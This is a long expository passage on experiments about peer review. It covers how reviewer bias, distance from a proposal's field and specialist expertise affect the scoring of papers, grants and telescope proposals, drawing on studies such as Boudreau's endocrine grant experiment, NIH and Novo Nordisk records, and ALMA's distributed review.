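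Even errors that need no special knowledge to spot can be very hard to see. According to the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies. Cole and colleagues, who ran that study in 2015, planted no errors. They asked people ranging from medical students to professors to look in the tables and figures of a published report for results that could not both be true. Readers who had published more papers found slightly more discrepancies, as did those who spent longer looking. Experience seems to help a little, but even the professors were far from reliable.

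### Results that reviewers want to see

Reviewers may also look harder for errors when they dislike a paper's conclusion. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested this by sending a fictitious paper to 75 guest reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology, 67 of whom replied. The paper was about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism said it did, which behaviourists firmly denied. Every reviewer received the same introduction and methods. Some saw a graph in which the rewarded children stayed interested, while others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the rewards appeared to have done harm.

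On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the same methods 4.2 on average when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were not. The paper also contained an unintended contradiction. (Boudreau describes it as deliberate, but Mahoney calls it an overlooked typing error.) According to the text, eight children were divided into three equal groups, which is impossible, and the results table showed twelve children. Only 25% of reviewers who saw welcome results pointed this out, compared with 71.4% of those who saw unwelcome results.

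That difference is large, but it comes from small groups, 3 of 12 reviewers against 10 of 14. Two other groups received ambiguous results, with a discussion that interpreted them in favour of behaviourism for one group and against it for the other. If reviewers search harder when they disagree, those who read the discussion against behaviourism should have noticed the contradiction more often, but 28.6% of them did, compared with 53.8% of those who read the favourable one. Chance could explain this result and part of the main one.

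A larger experiment supports Mahoney's main finding. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reports that Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals assess one of two versions of a trial report. One version found a benefit and the other found no difference. Both contained the same five errors, which Science News' *Journal bias* describes as subtle mistakes that only a careful and trained reader would find. Reviewers caught an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive version. About 97% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other.

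These figures also limit Boudreau's defence of panels. A panel can miss most of the errors in a paper as bad as Baxt's and still reject it, because any few of them are reason enough. Emerson's paper described an otherwise well-designed trial, and almost any panel of these reviewers would have passed it without mentioning its errors. A good trial with five small mistakes may well deserve publication, but a reader who trusted the journal to have found those mistakes would have been wrong.

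Mahoney's reviewers came from the field whose methods they were judging, so expertise did not protect them from this bias. It may even have given them a preferred answer. An outsider might have had no stake in whether rewards undermine children's interest, but neither experiment tested outsiders.

### Equations and brain scans

Outsiders may be more vulnerable to technical material that looks impressive and adds nothing. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) compared 81 adults with no training in neuroscience, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 experts. Participants read about psychological findings and rated an explanation of each. One of these findings was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it too. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The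 bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of each explanation also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the argument.

All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. But the untrained adults and the students also gave higher ratings when the explanation included the irrelevant neuroscience. Among the untrained adults, the average rating for bad explanations rose from about −0.7 to just above zero, on a scale from −3 to 3, while the rating for good explanations hardly changed. The neuroscience therefore narrowed the gap they saw between good and bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings, and it lowered their ratings of good explanations. The students' results suggest that one course in a subject is not enough to make people as resistant as the experts.

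Later studies confirm part of this. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students and again found that superfluous neuroscience made explanations more appealing. But this time it raised the ratings of good and bad explanations alike, which suggests a general bias toward neuroscience more than a reduced ability to tell good explanations from bad. Adding pictures of brain scans made no further difference. Michael and colleagues (2013) had already tried to reproduce a related claim, that a brain image makes an article more credible, but the image had little or no influence across ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people.

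Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments on the effect of irrelevant neuroscience and found that it was mild overall but varied a lot between studies. The effect was stronger for text than for images, and stronger when researchers asked how satisfying an explanation was than when they asked how convincing it was. Reviewers have to decide whether a claim is sound, so the original experiment, which asked about satisfaction, may overstate how much such material would mislead them.

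Mathematics can have a similar effect. For *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees and experience reading research. Each judged the quality of the research behind two published abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random.

Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper to an abstract. The sentence presented an equation that made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly. Eriksson did not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

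The people who weren't impressed by the equation were mostly from outside anthropology and sociology. They probably knew enough about equations to see that this one had nothing to do with the rest of the abstract. That fits Anderson's view that a scientist from another field can judge one aspect of a paper well if she has the relevant collateral knowledge. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one experiment with two abstracts, and people with different degrees may differ in other ways too. It was also reasonable for the others to be impressed, because researchers who put an equation in an abstract usually know what it means. An equation is a reasonable indirect sign of competence unless somebody has added it for show, and a reader who can't follow the mathematics can't easily tell when that has happened.

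## Experiments that vary who reviews

To find out whether experts judge work differently from outsiders, researchers have to give both groups the same work. This rarely happens in ordinary peer review, because editors send a paper to whoever they think knows the subject best, and reviewers turn down papers they don't want to read. Experts and outsiders have therefore mostly judged different papers, and any gap between their scores could come from differences between the papers. Assigning reviewers at random removes this problem.

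### A grant competition with random reviewers

The competition that gave the kidney specialist a thyroid proposal to review is probably the most thorough experiment of this kind. Boudreau and colleagues built it into a real grant programme on endocrine disease, which affects the glands and hormones. The university's president emailed an open invitation to the medical school and the wider university, and 150 proposals came in. Each had a single author, and they were short because the first round asked only for hypotheses and approaches. The scores mattered because the top twelve proposals would win $2,500 each and shape a second round worth $1 million.

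The team invited 180 of the medical school's most published researchers to review. A third had published on the disease, another third had not but had written a paper with someone who had, and the rest had no link to it. The 142 who accepted had published 101 papers on average, roughly ten times the applicants' average. Even the reviewers with no link to the disease were accomplished medical researchers, so the experiment can't show how well lay judges would have done.

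Each of the 142 reviewers scored 15 randomly chosen proposals, giving 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities, and the reviewers did not know or talk to one another. They rated each proposal's likely impact on disease care, patients or research. The average score was 5.7 and the most common score was 7. The reviewers disagreed a great deal, as reviewers usually do. Differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers accounted for 19%.

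### Comparing scores without knowing true quality

Nobody knew the true quality of the proposals, but the experiment could still measure the effect of distance because each proposal had many reviewers, who each reviewed many proposals.

Suppose the kidney specialist and a thyroid specialist both score two proposals, one about each of their fields. The kidney specialist gives the kidney proposal 5 and the thyroid proposal 7. The thyroid specialist gives both of them 7. She has scored the kidney proposal two points higher than her colleague did, and the thyroid proposal the same. The quality of the proposals can't explain this, since both women read the same two. Nor can general generosity, which would have raised both of her scores equally. Subtracting one gap from the other gives

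(7 − 5) − (7 − 7) = 2

Each specialist was the more distant reader once, so these two points contain the effect of distance twice. Distance added one point to a score. (The thyroid specialist also turns out to be one point more generous than her colleague, which is why the two of them agreed on the thyroid proposal.)

Boudreau and colleagues made this comparison across all 2,130 scores at once, with the model

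score = level of the proposal + level of the reviewer + β × distance + error

A proposal's level covers everything about it that affects all its reviewers alike, including its true quality. A reviewer's level is her general tendency to score high or low. The team converted distance into a percentile, so β is the expected difference in score between the closest pairings of reviewer and proposal and the most distant ones. Because reviewers were assigned at random, nobody could have matched them with proposals they were likely to favour.

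### Three accounts of distance

Distance could affect scores in several ways, and Boudreau and colleagues compared three accounts of how it might.

*PeerReview4All* assumed that distance only adds random error. If so, distant reviewers' scores should scatter more widely around the same average. If these reviewers also mark a proposal down because they feel unsure about it, their average should be lower.

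Expertise may also change what a reviewer notices. Research on expert thinking has found that specialists pick up details that other people miss. Anyone in medicine can see why a better thyroid treatment would help patients, but it may take a thyroid researcher to see that the proposed laboratory test doesn't work. Reviewers close to a proposal's field would then give lower scores if flaws are generally harder to see than merits, and higher scores if merits are harder to see.

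The third explanation is private interest, which could raise or lower a reviewer's scores. A thyroid researcher might favour thyroid proposals because attention to her field brings money to it, or she might mark them down because they compete with her own work. Either way, she should react most strongly to proposals very close to her own research. She should also react strongly to close proposals that are highly novel, since they could make her own approach obsolete.

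### Closer reviewers gave lower scores

Reviewers who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher, on average, than those who had. The difference was larger on the finer measure of distance. The main figure in the 2016 paper is a gap of 1.1 points between the closest and most distant pairings, while Boudreau's 2026 review of the field gives 0.86.

Both figures come from the same data. The 1.10 compares scores within each proposal but does not fully account for the possibility that some reviewers are more generous than others. The 0.86, the 2016 paper's preferred estimate, comes from the full model above, which also compares scores given by the same reviewer. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 0.7 to 1.5 and 0.2 to 1.5 respectively. "About one point" is a fair summary of either estimate, although the full model is also consistent with a much smaller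 effect.

One point is also the difference between the two extremes of distance. Two pairings picked at random are a third of the range apart on average, so distance would typically separate their scores by about 0.3 points. Distance appears to explain only a small share of the variation in scores for the same proposal, although Boudreau calls the share substantial. Adding the finer measure of distance to the published models raised the proportion of variation they explained from 26.3% to 27.5%. Distance still matters because it shifts scores in one direction, so averaging more scores from equally distant reviewers does not remove its effect.

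The results counted against the noise account. Distant reviewers gave higher scores on average, whereas noise alone would have left the average unchanged and caution would have lowered it. Their scores were also not more spread out. The spread was an estimated one-fifth or so smaller among the most distant pairings, though chance could explain that.

The evidence against private interest is more indirect. Scores rose steadily with distance, with no sudden change for the closest work, and the estimates imply that nearly every reviewer followed the pattern. There was no detectable difference between senior and junior reviewers, or between men and women. Boudreau and colleagues take this as inconsistent with private interest, which seems a little strong, because rivalry might grow gradually as two people's work overlaps more, which would also produce a steady slope. The comparisons between groups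 of reviewers used only about a third of the data and had wide margins of error.

The remaining explanation is that close reviewers notice more, and most of what they notice is bad. This fits all the main results, but the analysis used only the reviewers' scores, so nobody checked which flaws they had seen. The thyroid specialist might instead hold a thyroid proposal to a higher standard because she knows the best work in her field. Or the kidney specialist might give the applicant the benefit of the doubt, and a score of 7, when she can't follow the details. An experimenter could test these explanations by adding a flaw to some of the proposals that takes specialist knowledge to spot, and asking reviewers to list the problems they found.

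### Harsher is not the same as more accurate

None of this shows that the close reviewers were right. If a proposal deserves a 6, an expert's 5.5 and an outsider's 6.5 are equally wrong. To decide between them, the experiment would have needed ground truth, and it had none. (Some funding and telescope records, including those of the NIH and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, allow a comparison of reviewers by expertise, but without this experiment's random assignment of a broad pool.)

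Equal scatter in scores doesn't show equal accuracy either. Reviewers who can't follow the science might agree with each other only because they all respond to the same indirect signs. In the part of the data with the most background information, proposals that opened with an introductory section scored almost two points higher than others with similar measured characteristics. The experiment did not assign introductions at random, and applicants who write one may well have better ideas too. Still, this feature of presentation was associated with a larger difference in scores than distance was.

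Boudreau and colleagues looked for evidence of accuracy by ranking the 150 proposals twice, once with everyone's scores and once with only the scores of each proposal's closest reviewers. A proposal's position changed by 31.8 places on average, which is a lot given that two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50. Expertise can't explain all of the change, because the second ranking used fewer scores per proposal, and rankings based on fewer scores vary more, whoever gives them.

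The team then adjusted the experts' scores for each reviewer's generosity and for the remaining differences in distance. Among the better proposals, this moved the experts' ranking further from the larger group's. It should have moved closer if those factors alone had caused the difference. The team interprets this as a sign that experts can see fine differences between good proposals that outsiders miss. That is plausible, and it would be important because funding decisions depend on choosing between these proposals. But the experts' ranking could differ from the larger group's without being better. For example, experts might share a preference for certain methods, which would also show up more clearly after the adjustment.

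### How distance can scramble a ranking

Even a lean that says nothing about accuracy can change who gets funded. Suppose one proposal is worth 6 and another is worth 5.5. Close experts read the first and score it correctly, while distant reviewers read the second and each add a point:

first proposal: 6 + 0 = 6
second proposal: 5.5 + 1 = 6.5

If distant reviewers score more generously than close ones, a worse proposal can beat a better one because more of its reviewers were distant. Giving both proposals the same mix of close and distant reviewers would prevent this, but most funders try to find the closest available expert for each proposal. That works well in crowded fields and badly in fields with few experts or none to spare, so proposals in those fields may get an unearned advantage.

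A funder that knows the distances could subtract their average effect from the scores, and Boudreau and colleagues suggest a similar correction. Taking a point off the second proposal's score brings it back to 5.5 and restores the right order. But the correction works perfectly only if distance adds the same amount to every proposal's score.

If outsiders score higher because they miss flaws, they won't overrate every proposal by the same amount. Two proposals might both get 6.5 from outsiders, even though one has a hidden flaw that should lower its score by two points and the other has none. The outsiders are one point too generous on average, but subtracting a point from each score gives 5.5 for both, when the proposals deserve 4.5 and 6.5. The correction removes the average bias but still doesn't distinguish the two proposals. So it matters to a funder which explanation of the one-point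 gap is right, and the experiment could not determine that.

### The most novel proposals

Novelty showed a different pattern, with scores rising as proposals went from very little novelty to a moderate amount, then falling for the most novel fifth. An early draft, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), had described a uniform penalty, in which each standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about seven places out of 150. The published version replaced this with the curve, and on that account applicants are not penalized for moderately new ideas.

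Researchers cannot vary a proposal's novelty while holding everything else about it fixed, so this part of the study is observational. The researchers adjusted for other features, such as a proposal's topic and length and the applicant's publication record. They had this information only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores, or about 50 proposals at 14 reviewers each. After these adjustments, a straight-line fit puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel one. Without them, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03. Because the penalty appears only after many adjustments to data on few proposals, it is much less secure than the effect of distance. Boudreau defends the result as robust to a wide range of such adjustments but agrees that it is descriptive, not causal.

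Even a real penalty for novelty may not be a mistake. Reviewers may misread unfamiliar ideas because they interpret them with knowledge that no longer applies. But very novel ideas may also fail more often, in which case a fair reviewer should give them lower scores. The 2016 paper could not rule this out, and other research on novelty has the same problem. According to the 2012 draft, doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty.

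Boudreau and colleagues were puzzled that reviewers did not disagree more about the most novel proposals, since such work should have a wider range of possible outcomes. The scoring method may be part of the reason. Because reviewers give a single score, one who thinks an idea will probably fail but might transform the field and one who expects a solid, unexciting result might both give it a 5.

The researchers also tested whether close reviewers respond to novelty differently from distant ones. A thyroid specialist, for example, might be especially hostile to a radical thyroid idea, or especially able to see its promise. They found no significant interaction between distance and novelty, but the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly −2.5 to 1.7 points, so the study could have missed an effect larger than that of distance itself. The result doesn't support the idea that experts are the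 main opponents of novel work in their own field, but it is too imprecise to refute that idea.

### Adding a specialist to the usual reviewers

Journals have also tested the effect of expertise by adding one specialist to the usual reviewers. A statistician reviewing a paper on heart failure, for example, can bring the collateral knowledge that Anderson valued.

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomized trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish journal of internal medicine. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. Half of the manuscripts, chosen at random, also went to a statistician. For half, the journal suggested that the clinical reviewers use a checklist of what a good report should contain. Some manuscripts had both. Two assessors then rated 115 manuscripts before and after review, without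 knowing which group each belonged to. They scored 36 features from 1 to 5, for a total between 36 and 180.

The average manuscript started at 84.5. It improved by 4.5 points with the clinical reviewers alone, 4.7 with the checklist added, 9.1 with a statistician added, and 11.3 with both. Overall, adding a statistician increased the improvement by 5.5 points, while any benefit from the checklist was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's 95% interval for the statistician's effect, 4.3 to 6.7, looks too narrow for the variation reported, but a separate analysis in the same paper gives 3.4 to 8.5, which is still well above zero. The reviewers did not have to say whether they had used the checklist, so many may have ignored it.

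An extra 5.5 points is like raising five or six of the 36 features by one step each. Cobo and colleagues call the effect very small compared with the full scale, though it more than doubled the improvement that review normally brought. They also note that the manuscripts with a statistician had three reviewers and the others had two, so the benefit could have come from the additional reviewer. The detailed results suggest that both contributed. The largest gains were in statistical methods, clear reporting and study design, where a statistician ought to help, but organisation and style improved too, and almost any careful reader might have helped with those. A comparison group with a third clinical reviewer would have separated the two explanations.

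An earlier trial by the same team, with 43 manuscripts, found a smaller improvement that could have been chance. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of trials at biomedical journals, combined the two trials and found that a statistician improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (interval 0.19 to 0.98). This is a moderate effect from a single journal, and it concerns how well authors reported their work after revising it. The journal rejected only 16 of the 115 manuscripts, so the trial provided little evidence about whether a statistician helps editors choose which manuscripts to publish.

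### The dispute over librarians

A trial with librarians as reviewers produced the opposite result. It found little sign of better reporting but a clear change in editors' decisions. The trial covered systematic reviews, articles that try to gather all the research on a question and so depend on a thorough literature search. Its protocol, *Improving peer review of systematic reviews by involving librarians*, argued that ordinary reviewers may not know how authors should report a search or what might bias one, whereas librarians who specialise in searching do.

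Rethlefsen, Schroter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types*, randomised 400 manuscripts at *The BMJ*, *BMJ Open* and *BMJ Medicine*. All of them went through the journals' usual review, and editors also invited a librarian to review half of them. The researchers then assessed the literature searches in the revised manuscripts. According to Boudreau, 6.6% of the revised manuscripts in the librarian group met all the reporting criteria, compared with 2.2% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the risk of bias in the searches was almost identical in the two groups. But the journals had rejected 98 manuscripts in the librarian group and 70 in the other, a difference of 13.8 percentage points (interval 3.9 to 23.8).

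Rethlefsen and colleagues concluded that inviting librarians did not improve the searches, though it may have contributed to the extra rejections. Boudreau thinks this understates the result, because librarians had a substantial effect on whether papers were rejected, the decision that matters most to authors. Boudreau also objects to the comparison of revised manuscripts, of which there were 76 in the librarian group and 90 in the other. Boudreau argues that if librarians exposed the weakest searches and editors rejected those papers, the remaining papers in the two groups were no longer alike, which could have hidden a real improvement.

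The objection about the survivors is correct, but the bias would probably exaggerate the benefit of librarians, not understate it, because removing the weakest searches from the librarian group should make the rest of that group look better. The trial still found no clear benefit. A better reason for caution is that hardly any manuscripts in either group met all the criteria, which makes a moderate improvement hard to detect.

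Boudreau's claim about the rejections is better supported. Since the researchers assigned manuscripts at random, the invitation to a librarian is the most likely cause of the increase. It is less clear whether the librarians' expertise was responsible. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding a problem serious enough to get a manuscript rejected. With two independent reviewers, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of manuscripts would be rejected, and with three, 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. A third reviewer with no special knowledge would therefore raise the rejection rate by 13 percentage points, nearly the same as the increase in the trial.

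It is also unknown whether the additional manuscripts rejected in the librarian group deserved rejection. In a follow-up presented at the Peer Review Congress, librarians who had taken part believed that their reviews had made a difference, but they were a select and highly engaged group. Boudreau points out that somebody could still score the original submissions. If the manuscripts rejected in the librarian group had unusually poor searches, that would suggest that the librarians had helped editors identify weaker work. If their searches were no worse than the rest, the librarians may only have made the journals harsher. In the latest summary of the 2026 review, Boudreau makes a similar point about the whole field, where experiments have shown changes in people's behaviour more clearly than improvements in their judgement.

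### Testing whether closer experts predict better

Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered an experiment to measure accuracy directly by having biomedical scientists predict the outcomes of research projects. The trial first compares each scientist's publications with the text of the proposals. To take part, a scientist must be minimally competent to judge the proposals and have at least one close match and one distant match among them. Each participant is then randomly assigned one kind or the other.

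Each reviewer in the trial predicts a project's results, such as how many publications and citations it will produce, its mentions in the press and in policy documents, and its clinical collaborations. Her error is the difference between her prediction and the result, so if she expects six papers and the project produces ten, she is off by four. Unlike an impact score, a prediction can be right or wrong, so the trial can show whether close experts are more accurate and not just harsher.

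Franzoni also plans to average the predictions of groups of experts and non-experts and compare the averages with the predictions of single experts. A group of non-experts could predict better than a single expert if they don't all make the same mistake.

There are reasons to doubt that close expertise will help much. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) notes that forecasting studies have generally found little or no advantage for people who know the topic. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined predictions of the results of 100 social-science projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but those in the relevant field were no more accurate than the rest, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. However, *Expert predictions and errors in research funding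 decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) found in funding records that domain experts' assessments had predictive value.

Forecasting the result of a social-science experiment is also rather different from reviewing a medical proposal. Many people have sensible intuitions about whether a cash payment will change somebody's behaviour, but few have any about whether a particular protein will bind to a particular receptor, so specialist knowledge might be more useful in judging medical proposals.

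Franzoni planned for at least 490 predictions and hoped for about twice as many. The trial was due to run until mid-March 2026, and Franzoni and Stanaj do not appear to have published its results yet. The results will apply to projects that already had countable outcomes, which presumably means funded projects. Reviewers also have to recognise proposals that should not get money, and a test on funded projects may make that look harder or easier than it is.

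## Funding and telescope records compared by reviewer expertise

Until Franzoni's trial has results, the best evidence on whether reviewers judge more accurately when their expertise is closer to the work comes from funders' records. These records are large, and some can be matched to what the research later produced, which was not possible in the endocrine experiment. Their weakness is that the funders did not assign reviewers at random.

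### Information and favouritism at the NIH

A reviewer who works on an applicant's subject might help the application because she can see how good it is, or because she wants her own subject to get the money. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to separate these two influences on NIH panels. The figures below come from an earlier draft, Li (2013), and may differ slightly from the published ones.

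When a reviewer comes from the applicants' field, her information widens the gap between strong and weak applications' chances of funding, and her favouritism raises the average chance. Suppose that a strong application has a 30% chance and a weak one 20% when nobody influential on the panel knows their subject. If a reviewer from the field brings only information, the chances might become 35% and 15%. If she brings only favouritism, they might become 33% and 23%. If she brings both, they become 38% and 18%.

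Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But people tend to cite good scientists, so an applicant whom many panel members have cited may do well because the applicant is good. To address this problem, Li used the difference between permanent and temporary members of NIH panels. A typical panel had 15 to 30 permanent members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups had similar scientific qualifications, but the permanent members had more influence.

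Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of panel members. For example, two permanent members might have cited one applicant's work, and two temporary members the other's. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that such applicants were of statistically similar quality. If the applicant cited by permanent members still did better, the likely reason was those members' influence.

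Measuring the quality of rejected applications was harder. The NIH expects so much preliminary evidence for its large grants that scientists often apply with the work nearly finished, and they tend to publish it even if they aren't funded, as Li explains in Kellogg Insight's *when the experts are biased*. Li matched the titles of applications to the titles and abstracts of the same applicants' papers. For both funded and unfunded applicants, Li counted only papers published too early for the grant to have affected them, and used their citations to measure the quality of the applications.

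The draft covers almost 100,000 applications. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, which would turn a 20% chance into 20.6%. An improvement in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation had the same effect. The panels were also better informed about these applicants. Li's measure of how well panel decisions tracked quality was over 50% higher for applicants whom at least one permanent member had cited.

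Li then estimated that if panels treated these applicants like everybody else, which would remove both the favouritism and the information, the quality of NIH-supported research would fall by 2–3%, as measured by citations and publications. In the published abstract, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's summary of the article describes the familiar reviewers' predictions of citations as at least slightly better.

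So the net gain was small, and it depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. Members of a specialty write many of the citations that its papers receive, so a panel member who shares their tastes would be good at predicting citations, whether or not those tastes were sound. The comparison is also between close reviewers with more influence and close reviewers with less, so it does not show what would happen if a kidney specialist replaced a thyroid specialist. And the favouritism may not have been towards a subject, since a reviewer who has cited a scientist may just like that scientist's work.

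### Predicting results at the Novo Nordisk Foundation

The NIH destroys its reviewers' individual scores after each meeting, so Li could not see how the close members themselves had scored. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of mostly medical research, keeps its reviewers' scores. Franzoni and colleagues obtained 16,636 scores that 72 of its committee members had given to 5,769 proposals between 2012 and 2018. The members had submitted them separately, before their committees met.

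Franzoni and colleagues measured closeness by using a language model to compare each proposal's title and summary with the reviewer's earlier publications. One endocrinologist's work had a similarity of 0.41 with a proposal on brain disorders, 0.78 with one on colorectal cancer and 0.93 with one on pre-diabetes in obese patients. The researchers counted the closest quarter of pairings, those above about 0.83, as expert. A reviewer could therefore be an expert on one proposal but not another, and the analysis compared each reviewer's close pairings with the same reviewer's distant ones.

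Only proposals that won funding had results to collect, which covered at least five years and included publications, citations and attention in the press and policy documents. This biases the comparison as well as limiting the data, because funded proposals with bad scores are unusual. If a proposal won money although one reviewer disliked it, it probably had some strength that persuaded the others. Among the funded projects, those that non-experts had scored in the worst fifth published nearly 50% more than those they had scored in the best fifth. Taken at face value, this would mean that funders should do the opposite of what non-experts advise.

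Franzoni and colleagues dealt with this using a standard two-stage method from the economist James Heckman. The first stage uses all the proposals, funded or not, to estimate each one's chance of funding from its score and other known features. The second stage predicts the results of the funded projects from their scores, and adds a correction for hidden strengths:

correction = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the estimated chance of funding, z is the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. The correction is 0.35 for a funded proposal that had an 80% chance and 1.75 for one that had a 10% chance. The second correction is larger because a proposal that succeeded against such odds probably had more in its favour than the data show.

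The correction works best with a variable that affects which projects get funded but not how they turn out. Franzoni and colleagues used the reviewer's workload, which ranged from 1 to 189 applications a month and which she could hardly control. This choice is reasonable, but workload may not be fully unrelated to outcomes, because busy months are those with large calls, which may attract a different kind of research. The analysis adjusts for grant size and the level of competition, and experts' scores also predicted results better in an ordinary regression without the correction.

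With the correction, scores in general predicted very little, except those from experts. Proposals that an expert scored one fifth lower went on to earn about 46% fewer citations. Franzoni and colleagues report this as 63%, but that number is a difference in logarithms. Non-experts' scores had no reliable relationship with any of the results. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* did not give more predictive scores either, although there were weak signs that they had more influence over which proposals won.

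### Good at ordering, bad at levels

Franzoni and colleagues also found that the experts made larger errors than the non-experts. The two results are compatible because a reviewer can rank projects correctly and still misjudge how well each will do. Suppose an expert places three projects in the first, second and third fifths of all results, and they end up in the second, third and fourth. Her order is perfect, but every prediction is too high. In the model of scoring, she has good discrimination and a generous lean.

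The study measures error as the number of fifths between a reviewer's score and the project's eventual position. For publications, the error averaged 1.98 for experts and 1.74 for non-experts. Experts were least accurate when they gave a project a top score, with an average error of 2.29 fifths, compared with 2.08 for non-experts.

Neither figure is good. If top scores had nothing to do with results, a project with a top score would be equally likely to land in any fifth, and the average error would be

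(0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2

A top score from an expert was therefore slightly worse than no information for predicting how a project would rank among the funded ones. This comparison may be unfair to the experts, because the proposals closest to their expertise tended to ask for less money, and smaller grants pay for fewer papers. But experts still overrate their favourites in the main analysis, which adjusts for the amount requested. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own subject or deliberately promote weak proposals from it.

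There is much less evidence for the other half of their conclusion, that experts are accurate when they say no. Experts gave 1,466 scores in the bottom two fifths, and only 14 of these went to proposals that won funding. Those 14 had fairly small errors. But the statistical model fits a straight line across all the scores, and nearly 90% of the experts' scores for funded projects were in the top two fifths, so its estimates for low scores are mostly extrapolation. The other 1,452 low scores went to proposals that weren't funded, so nobody knows how accurate they were. A funder could test this by paying for a few proposals that its experts had rejected.

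The bigger uncertainty is how reviewers were assigned. Foundation staff chose them partly for their expertise, and mainstream proposals may be both easier to match with an expert and easier to predict. Comparing each reviewer with herself removes only some of this problem, as Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge, but Franzoni's randomised trial avoids it.

### Astronomers rank their rivals

Observatories choose among proposals as funders do, but they award observing time instead of money. The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of radio antennas in Chile, gets about 1,700 proposals a year and can accept roughly one in seven. Since 2021 it has had applicants review one another's proposals. Each team names a reviewer, who must rank ten proposals from other teams from 1 (best) to 10. Reviewers don't know who wrote the proposals. If a reviewer doesn't submit the rankings,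 ALMA rejects their own team's proposal.

Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, studied the first full year, with 1,016 reviewers and almost 15,000 rankings. After ranking their proposals, reviewers said whether each was in their own field, a field they knew something about, or one they knew little or nothing about. Each reviewer had to use every rank from 1 to 10 once, so the rankings from a group that leaned neither high nor low should be spread evenly. Rankings from reviewers judging their own field were spread evenly. Reviewers with some knowledge of the field placed proposals a little higher than an even spread would, and those with little or no knowledge placed them clearly lower.

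Reviewers answered the question about their knowledge after ranking the proposals, so this result may not show that outsiders are harsher. An astronomer may have ranked a confusing proposal ninth because it was badly written, and then concluded that she didn't know the field. Donovan Meyer and colleagues also measured expertise by the keywords reviewers had chosen beforehand, which the rankings could not have influenced. In 799 cases ALMA had to give reviewers proposals on topics related to their keywords but not covered by them, and reviewers ranked those proposals higher than average, the opposite of the pattern for self-reported knowledge.

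ALMA's records also show how little two reviewers agree. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, analysed more than 160,000 reviews from 2011 to 2025, including those from ALMA's former expert panels. When two reviewers had read the same two proposals, they ranked them in the same order 56–57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Panel members agreed no more often before they met. In the newer system, about a quarter of the proposals were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another.

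Agreement gives a rough idea of how accurate a single reviewer could be. Suppose there is a correct order for each pair, and each reviewer finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.565

which gives p = 0.68. A typical reviewer would get about two pairs in three right. If reviewers share the same mistakes, the true figure is lower. It may also be that many pairs have no correct order, because astronomers differ about which questions matter.

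Panel discussion raised agreement to between 63% and 71%. This doesn't show that the panels became more accurate, since one confident member can persuade the rest of something false. Career stage made almost no difference to agreement under the newer system. Students agreed with the most senior astronomers nearly as often as senior astronomers agreed among themselves.

### A good comment can come with a bad judgement

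ALMA's reviewers also write comments, and in 2025 Carpenter and Corvillón had 228 volunteer reviewers grade other reviewers' comments on proposals that the volunteers had reviewed too. The volunteers didn't see the ranks or the authors. They rated 54% of the comments as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low. Comments from people who had said they knew little about the field got about the same grades as those from people who worked in it.

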